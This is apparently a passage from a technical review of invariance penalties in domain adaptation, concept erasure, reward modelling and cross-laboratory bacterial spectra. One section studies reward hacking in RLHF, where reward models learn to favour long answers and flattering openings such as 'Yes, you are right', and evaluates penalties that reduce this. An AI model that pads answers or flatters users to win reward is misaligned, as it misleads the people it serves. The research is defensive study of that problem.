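Using target labels to choose the best model across all the algorithms gave 93.2% on this pair, above the 90.9% of a network trained on labelled target data. Some of that is luck, because the choice was among more than 1,000 checkpoints and was made on the same people used for the final score. Xiong and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of models chosen from every algorithm, or labelling a few target examples, reduced but did not eliminate the accuracy lost by selecting models without labels.

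### Does strong pretraining remove the benefit?

A better pretrained network can improve target accuracy as much as a penalty does. On the original Office-31, a ResNet with no penalty matched AlexNet with the MMD method JAN. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026) review several studies of this effect in *PAS*. They report that Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that the best pretraining, even without access to the target, beat the best adaptation methods. With a modern network, older adaptation methods did better than newer ones, but no method was consistently best and some lowered accuracy.

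Diniz and colleagues' own score, PAS, predicts how well adaptation will work before any adaptation takes place. It uses the pretrained features to measure the distance from each target image to the centre of each source class. If d₁ is the shortest distance and d₂ the next shortest, the score is the average of

$$\frac{d_2-d_1}{d_2}.$$

An image 0.2 from the nearest class and 0.5 from the next contributes 0.6. On standard image benchmarks, the score correlated strongly with accuracy after adaptation. This suggests that much of the final accuracy depends on how well the pretrained features already separate the target's classes.

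But networks without pretraining do not always benefit more from a penalty. Diniz and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Tang and Jia in which no method for adapting from synthetic to real images beat source-only training unless the network was pretrained. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, report particularly strong results for networks trained from scratch. Their method adds an adversarial penalty to contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give two altered copies of an image similar features. Contrastive learning on unlabelled images is itself a form of pretraining, so the results do not show what the penalty would achieve alone.

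A small study of text suggests that the benefit depends on whether the pretraining covered the target domain. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, kept pretrained language models fixed and trained a small network on their outputs to classify reviews from Yelp and Amazon as positive or negative. They tested it on film reviews and financial news. During training, the penalties also used the test sentences, without their labels.

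DANN, MMD and their combination changed macro F1 by between −0.020 and +0.003 on film reviews, which resemble the training data. Macro F1 is the average over the two classes of a score that combines precision and recall. The table gives results on financial news for two general-purpose Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and for FinBERT, a small model pretrained on financial text.

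| Penalty | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.923 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.891 |

The penalties help the general-purpose models, but DANN lowers FinBERT's score. Tran and colleagues suggest that DANN removes the financial knowledge that makes FinBERT useful. MMD does not lower the score here, and adding it to DANN recovers most of the loss, which is unexpected under their explanation.

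The financial test set has only 93 sentences, so the drop of 0.106 that DANN causes in FinBERT amounts to roughly ten sentences. Each figure in the table also comes from a single random seed. A larger Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, was run with three seeds, and the standard deviation between them was up to 0.118, more than FinBERT's drop. The penalty weights were also fixed in advance, so a lower λ might have avoided the drop.

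Without a penalty, the small model scored 0.309, little better than the 0.28 it would have scored by labelling every sentence negative. Its large gain may have come mainly from the penalties correcting a shifted threshold between positive and negative, as they would for the hospital scanner that adds 3 to every feature.

The order of training had a larger effect than any penalty in the study. With DANN, MMD and a contrastive loss together, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.428 when trained directly for financial news, and 0.944 when it adapted to film reviews first.

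### Which pattern holds

The clearest pattern is that DANN compares better with ERM when it has access to target data. It is usually slightly behind ERM on DomainBed, where it can only match the training domains to one another, but gains several points on Office-31 and its modern version, where it matches the source to the target. Many of the larger gains depend on using target labels to choose the model. However, DANN also leads on the brain scans under eight rules that choose the model without target labels, which suggests that the advantage doesn't always depend on them.

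The type of shift also matters. CORAL beats ERM by 0.3 points on ordinary PACS with source validation, where every domain has the same classes, and by 8.5 points on open-domain PACS. The two studies use different networks and tuning, but the results by class on Office-Home support the same conclusion. When no target data is available, penalties therefore seem most useful if the training domains lead the network to use style or background as a clue to the class. They add little when only the style changes and ERM already uses strong augmentation.

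The evidence on pretraining is weaker. Strong pretraining leaves less room for improvement but does not always remove the benefit of adaptation. Xiong and colleagues trained their brain-scan networks from scratch and used pretrained networks for the other images. When they used target labels to select the model, adaptation helped in 10 of the 11 pairs, so it must have helped in most pairs with pretrained networks and most pairs without.

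## Removing a nuisance or protected attribute: what is lost and what remains detectable

To check whether a penalty has hidden an attribute, such as an author's race or an answer's length, one has to measure how well someone could recover the attribute from the features. Target accuracy doesn't measure this, and the discriminator used in training is a poor guide to it.

### A fresh classifier recovers what the adversary missed

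Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied gradient reversal to tweets. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, encoded each tweet while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age. The two tasks were to predict whether the emojis removed from a tweet were positive or negative, and whether the tweet mentioned another user. "Race" meant African-American or Standard American English, inferred from the writer's location and wording, so it was unusually hard to hide. The groups and classes were balanced, so guessing scores 50%.

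After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its features. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task and hidden attribute | Task, no adversary | Attacker, no adversary | Task, with adversary | Attacker, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 56.0 |
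| Mention, race | 81.2 | 71.5 | 81.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 57.3 |

The adversary scored near 50% in every case. On the sentiment task it scored 49.0%, which by itself would suggest that the attribute had been removed, but the attacker scored 56.0% on the same features. With 10,000 test tweets the standard error is half a point, so chance can't explain the gap. On tweets the encoder had never seen, the attacker reached 59.7%.

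An attacker's accuracy a implies a total variation distance of at least 2a − 1 between the groups' features. By this measure, the adversary reduced the difference this attacker could detect on the sentiment task from 0.29 to 0.12, but it also lowered task accuracy by 2.7 points.

A more likely explanation than overfitting is that the adversary could not adapt quickly enough to the changing features, a problem that a classifier trained on the finished features doesn't have. Overfitting was not the main cause, because attackers trained on 90% of the encoder's own training tweets still scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on the other 10%.

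Strengthening the adversary did not consistently help. Using two adversaries at once raised the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 57.4%, using five lowered it to 54.8%, and with ten the network could not learn the sentiment task. Widening the adversary from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000 did not help on this task. At λ = 5, sentiment accuracy stayed at 50%.

Elazar and Goldberg also made race and sentiment correlated, with one dialect supplying 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. On such tweets, the class-rate bound limits features with no information about race to 70% accuracy. The network with an adversary scored 76.8%. The rise in unpenalised accuracy from 67.4% to 79.5% suggests that the test tweets were imbalanced in the same way. If they were, the 76.8% score alone proves that race was still detectable.

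The attacker in this experiment scored 60.6% even though it used balanced tweets, which prevented it from predicting race from sentiment. This balancing made the experiment closer to a test of conditional invariance, which features containing only the sentiment would satisfy.

### Erasure under one kernel

MMD needs no adversary, so a kernel method might avoid the problem. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove gender from GloVe vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers. Their method finds and deletes the direction in the kernel's feature space φ(z) that best predicts gender. It then trains a network to produce ordinary word vectors whose features φ(z) are close to the edited ones.

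Before erasure, classifiers identified a word's gender label more than 99% of the time, whichever kernel they used. The table gives their percentage accuracy after erasure. Chance is about 49%.

| Kernel used for erasure | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial kernel, fixed settings | Gaussian kernel, fixed settings | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
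| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Equal mixture of kernels | 49 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

The settings of the fixed attackers differ from those used for erasure, so changing a kernel's parameters is enough to undo the protection.

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so no classifier could recover gender if the method made the two groups' mean embeddings equal. But φ(z) has length 1 for every z, because k(z, z) = 1, and deleting a direction from φ(z) shortens it. So for most words, no vector has exactly the φ that the deletion produces. The network can only approximate it, and other classifiers still find gender in the resulting vectors.

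An MMD penalty compares the groups' actual features, so it avoids this particular difficulty, but it still depends on the bandwidth. Suppose a feature is spread like a standard normal overall, but the two groups occupy alternating stripes, with densities proportional to

$$e^{-z^2/2}\,(1\pm\cos 10z).$$

A classifier that learns the stripes is right 82% of the time. Squared MMD is about 0.09 with σ = 0.1 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with σ = 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any batch.

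The erasure did little damage to the word vectors. The correlation between their similarities and human judgements of similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. In a separate test on BERT features of short biographies, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. These losses are small, but the method left gender 97% recoverable, so they don't measure the loss from fully removing it.

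The erasure did reduce a score for how strongly male and female names were associated with science and art in the word vectors, from 1.56 to about 0.74. Linear erasure achieved the same reduction. Erasure can therefore weaken a stereotype without hiding the attribute, so a designer needs to decide which of these goals matters.

### What a sound audit requires

An audit has to freeze the encoder and train new attackers until they stop improving. These attackers should differ from the critics used in training. The LEACE theorem shows that equal means across groups are enough to defeat any linear attacker trained in the usual way, so a linear attacker is a weak test of a penalty that matches means. A CORAL penalty that also matches means should be tested with attackers that can use differences beyond means and covariances.

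The test examples should be new to the encoder as well as to the attacker, since unseen tweets raised the attacker's accuracy by 3.7 points in Elazar and Goldberg's study. The test set should also be large, because with 100 examples the standard error is 5 points, and an attacker with 56% accuracy would be hard to distinguish from chance. Choosing the best of many attackers by its test score overstates the leak, so one should choose the attacker on one set and score it on another.

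When one group is larger than the other, the baseline accuracy is the larger group's share of the data. An accuracy well below 50% on balanced data also reveals the attribute, because reversing the predictions puts it above 50%. Even a good audit gives only a lower bound on what is detectable, since a better attacker may detect more.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train several nonlinear classifiers to predict the erased attribute and report the highest accuracy among them. They repeat this test throughout the erasure to show how much task accuracy is lost at each step. On BERT features fine-tuned for the task, the classifiers still scored 12 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier method on each of three tasks, two of which used tweets from the same collection that Elazar and Goldberg used for race.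 After the paper's own method, Obliviator, they scored close to chance on all three.

Obliviator measures the dependence between features and attribute by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), estimated as

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

where K and L contain the kernel values for every pair of feature vectors and every pair of attribute values, and H subtracts averages. For two groups, HSIC is proportional to p²(1 − p)² times the squared MMD between them, where p is one group's share of the data. So this part of Obliviator is an MMD penalty, and at the same weight it is about eight times weaker when one group makes up 10% of the data than when the groups are equal.

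Obliviator's optimisation differs from adding a single MMD term to ordinary training. It removes the attribute over many rounds, each with a new encoder. Between rounds, it solves an eigenvalue problem to make task information easier for the next encoder to find. The method repeatedly edits finished features, so its results don't show that such a term would do as well.

### What full erasure costs

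With the task labels, Obliviator removed race from the tweets with minimal loss of accuracy. Removing gender from biographies lowered accuracy more, especially with BERT features and no profession labels. With profession labels and features from a newer language model, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, fully erasing gender lowered accuracy only slightly.

Akbari and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent in the world. That explains differences between models, but some trade-off remains whenever some professions have more women than others, because the class-rate bound applies to every model, however well it separates profession from gender. Consistent with this, erasing race from the tweet representations lowered accuracy more as the researchers made race and sentiment more strongly correlated.

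The accuracy lost to erasure also depends on the network. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) compared methods on sentiment and race with the same kind of tweets. INLP, which repeatedly deletes the directions that a linear classifier uses, lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with BERT and by 14.2 points with DeBERTa, a similar network. With BERT, INLP also reduced the gap between dialects in how often the model recognised each sentiment, from 0.267 to 0.196.

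A method that does not require invariance did better. It gives less weight to training tweets whose dialect is easy to detect. With BERT, it cut the gap to 0.124 and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. Invariance may be stricter than necessary if the purpose is equal treatment and the features don't need to hide the protected attribute.

### Reward models and the length of an answer

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model then learns to write needlessly long answers.

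Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, treat length as the attribute to hide. They sort answers into M bins by length and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

Here r is the reward, x the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected answer, σ the sigmoid function, and P_m the distribution of rewards in bin m. A conditional version of the penalty compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers.

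The class-rate bound shows that the marginal version limits accuracy if long answers really are better on average. If 30% of short answers and 60% of long ones are good, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 0.3.

The number of bins also changes the effect of a given λ. Ten bins form 45 pairs and 30 bins form 435, so the same λ multiplies almost ten times as many terms. With more bins, each MMD estimate is noisier because it uses fewer answers. A batch of 128 comparisons has 256 answers, or about nine per bin when there are 30 bins.

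The team tried values of λ from 0.1 to 100 with 10, 20 and 30 bins on Llama-3 8B, an open language model from 2024. As λ rose, the reward models ranked shorter answers higher. Across all runs, language models trained with either version generally did better against the starting model than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a fixed length deduction. On these data, the penalty reduced the preference for length without an obvious loss of quality.

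Bias also fell in the other tests, but with more exceptions. In one, the researchers altered review datasets so that every positive training review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table gives averages over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how much mentioning it shifts the predicted sentiment, regardless of direction.

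| Reviews | Measure | No penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy (%) | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB films | Accuracy (%) | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 |
| | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | Accuracy (%) | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 |
| | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

On Yelp and Amazon, the conditional penalty is best on both measures. On IMDB it has the lowest bias, but its accuracy is 57.6%, which is close to chance for two classes, and random predictions have little bias of any kind.

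The large drop in flattery is hard to interpret. The training data favoured answers that began "Yes, you are right", and the metric was the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained that phrase. This share was 92.7% without a penalty, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty. But if a model used the phrase in 97% of its answers to every prompt, all 50 answers would contain it for only about 22% of prompts, so the share could fall to 19.8% while the model still flattered users almost every time.

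The marginal penalty reduced discrimination by age, gender and race more than the conditional penalty did. It lowered the average discrimination score from 0.121 to 0.058, while the conditional penalty lowered it to 0.084. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found little change in answer quality over the penalty strengths tested. Some scores rose even though the averages fell. When only a name indicated a person's gender, the conditional penalty raised the gender discrimination score from 0.181 to 0.264.

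### Factored reward models

All these penalties require naming the attribute in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this. Its reward model, CausalRM, splits the features into a causal part, which the reward head uses, and a non-causal part, which it ignores. An adversary is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make that prediction harder.

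The usual adversarial term, as in DANN, penalizes information about the attribute in the features that the head uses, whereas CausalRM's penalizes information about the reward in the features that the head ignores. CausalRM's adversarial term does not remove length from the causal part, which the head uses. That depends on a separate term that limits how much information the causal part can carry.

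The team compared CausalRM with the binned MMD penalty and with ODIN, a 2024 method that predicts quality and length separately. The first three columns of figures are for mathematics problems. Sensitivity to length is the standard deviation of the average rewards across length groups. For the last two columns, the team added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones, then tested on dialogues where the phrase was uninformative. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs that the model ranks correctly.

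| Reward model | Maths, familiar data | Maths, new data | Sensitivity to length | Dialogue, familiar data | Dialogue, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | – | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| ODIN | 68.8 | 83.2 | 0.12 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD | 69.3 | 83.6 | 0.09 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 0.03 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

All three methods are more accurate than the standard model, so reducing sensitivity to these attributes did not lower accuracy here. Removing the adversary raised CausalRM's sensitivity to length from 0.03 to 0.13 and lowered its accuracy on new maths data by 4.1 points. Too strong an adversary also lowered accuracy, which was stable for adversarial weights between 0.01 and 0.1 but fell at 0.2.

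In another test, Yang and colleagues took correct solutions and changed only the final answer, making it wrong. CausalRM lowered its reward in 86% of cases, and the standard model did so in 65%. This is evidence that CausalRM had not become insensitive to everything.

However, equal average rewards across lengths don't prove that the reward is independent of length, because the spread of the rewards could still vary with length. Equal averages also don't show whether the features used to compute the reward encode length, so those features would need a separate audit.

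### Bacterial spectra from different laboratories

Hospitals identify bacteria by mass spectrometry, using the spectrum of protein masses as a fingerprint. The spectra also reflect the instrument and the laboratory's procedures. The goal is to remove this nuisance variation so that predictions work at new laboratories.

García-Navarro, Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically Informed Representation Learning for Robust Cross-Center Generalization of MALDI-TOF Mass Spectrometry*, compared methods on six groups of bacteria. They trained on data from five centres and tested on two others: Viollier, a Swiss diagnostic company, and a university hospital in Göttingen, whose spectra differ more. The table gives balanced accuracy for three choices of training centre. Guessing scores 16.7%. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns features by compressing and reconstructing its input.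 The VAE in this study has a separate decoder for each centre.

| Training centres | Test centre | Plain network | DANN | VAE | VAE with CORAL | DALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Viollier | 91.1 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 82.1 | 91.1 |
| | Göttingen | 87.0 | 94.9 | 61.8 | 24.0 | 94.9 |
| Madrid | Viollier | 89.9 | 83.0 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 90.6 |
| | Göttingen | 88.4 | 90.3 | 59.1 | 17.5 | 94.5 |
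| Basel-Land | Viollier | 84.3 | 60.1 | 38.6 | 56.4 | 91.0 |
| | Göttingen | 86.0 | 64.9 | 30.0 | 45.8 | 94.9 |

The plain network uses the raw spectra without alignment. It beats CORAL in all 12 of the study's combinations and DANN in eight. With all five training centres, DANN is 0.9 points behind the plain network at Viollier and 7.9 points ahead at Göttingen, so the adversarial penalty helped where the shift was large.

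This doesn't show that DANN's penalty is better than CORAL's, because DANN's encoder learned from the species labels, while the CORAL penalty was added to a VAE trained only to reconstruct the spectra. The fairer comparison for CORAL is with the same VAE without the penalty. CORAL raises accuracy in all six combinations that use one of the three smallest centres and lowers it in the other six. Average accuracy is 47.0% with the penalty and 50.5% without it. This version of CORAL compares only covariances, and the team reports only one penalty weight.

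The centres also have very different mixes of bacteria. *Enterococcus faecium* makes up 47% of the spectra from the Robert Koch Institute in Germany and under 4% of those from Madrid. Based on the proportions of all six groups, if the features had identical distributions at these two centres, the error rates there would add up to at least 0.53. DANN's high accuracy at unseen centres suggests that its features were far from fully aligned.

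DALMA, the team's own method, aligns spectra within each species by pulling them towards that species' own normal distribution in feature space, whichever centre they come from. With all five training centres and a single shared decoder, this change alone raised accuracy at Göttingen from 51.1% to 93.8%. The change also introduced species labels, which the VAE had lacked, so the gain combines conditional alignment with ordinary supervision.

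### Where the fields agree

In some tests on tweets, reward models and spectra, reducing an attribute's influence did little harm to accuracy or even improved it. The attribute was misleading at test time in the reward-model tests with planted cues and in DANN's result at Göttingen, and it was irrelevant to the task on the balanced tweets. Accuracy tends to fall when the attribute is correlated with the label, as gender is with profession, or when the penalty also removes information about the task, as the conditional penalty did on IMDB.

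The penalty that works best differs between fields. Gradient reversal left race detectable in representations of tweets, yet it gave good transfer between laboratories. These results are compatible because a model can transfer well as long as its prediction head does not rely on the attribute, even if the representation still contains it. Keeping the attribute secret requires removing it from the representation. MMD reduced several biases in reward models, where it acts only on the reward, a single number. This is much easier than acting on the hundreds of features in a text encoder, where a kernel loses power. CORAL has the weakest results here, but they come from one study of one version of the penalty.

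Conditional alignment did better than marginal alignment on two of the three review datasets, and DALMA's success with spectra also supports conditional alignment. But the marginal penalty gave the lower average discrimination score. The choice between them therefore depends on how the attribute and the label came to be related, which can differ between two attributes of the same reward model.
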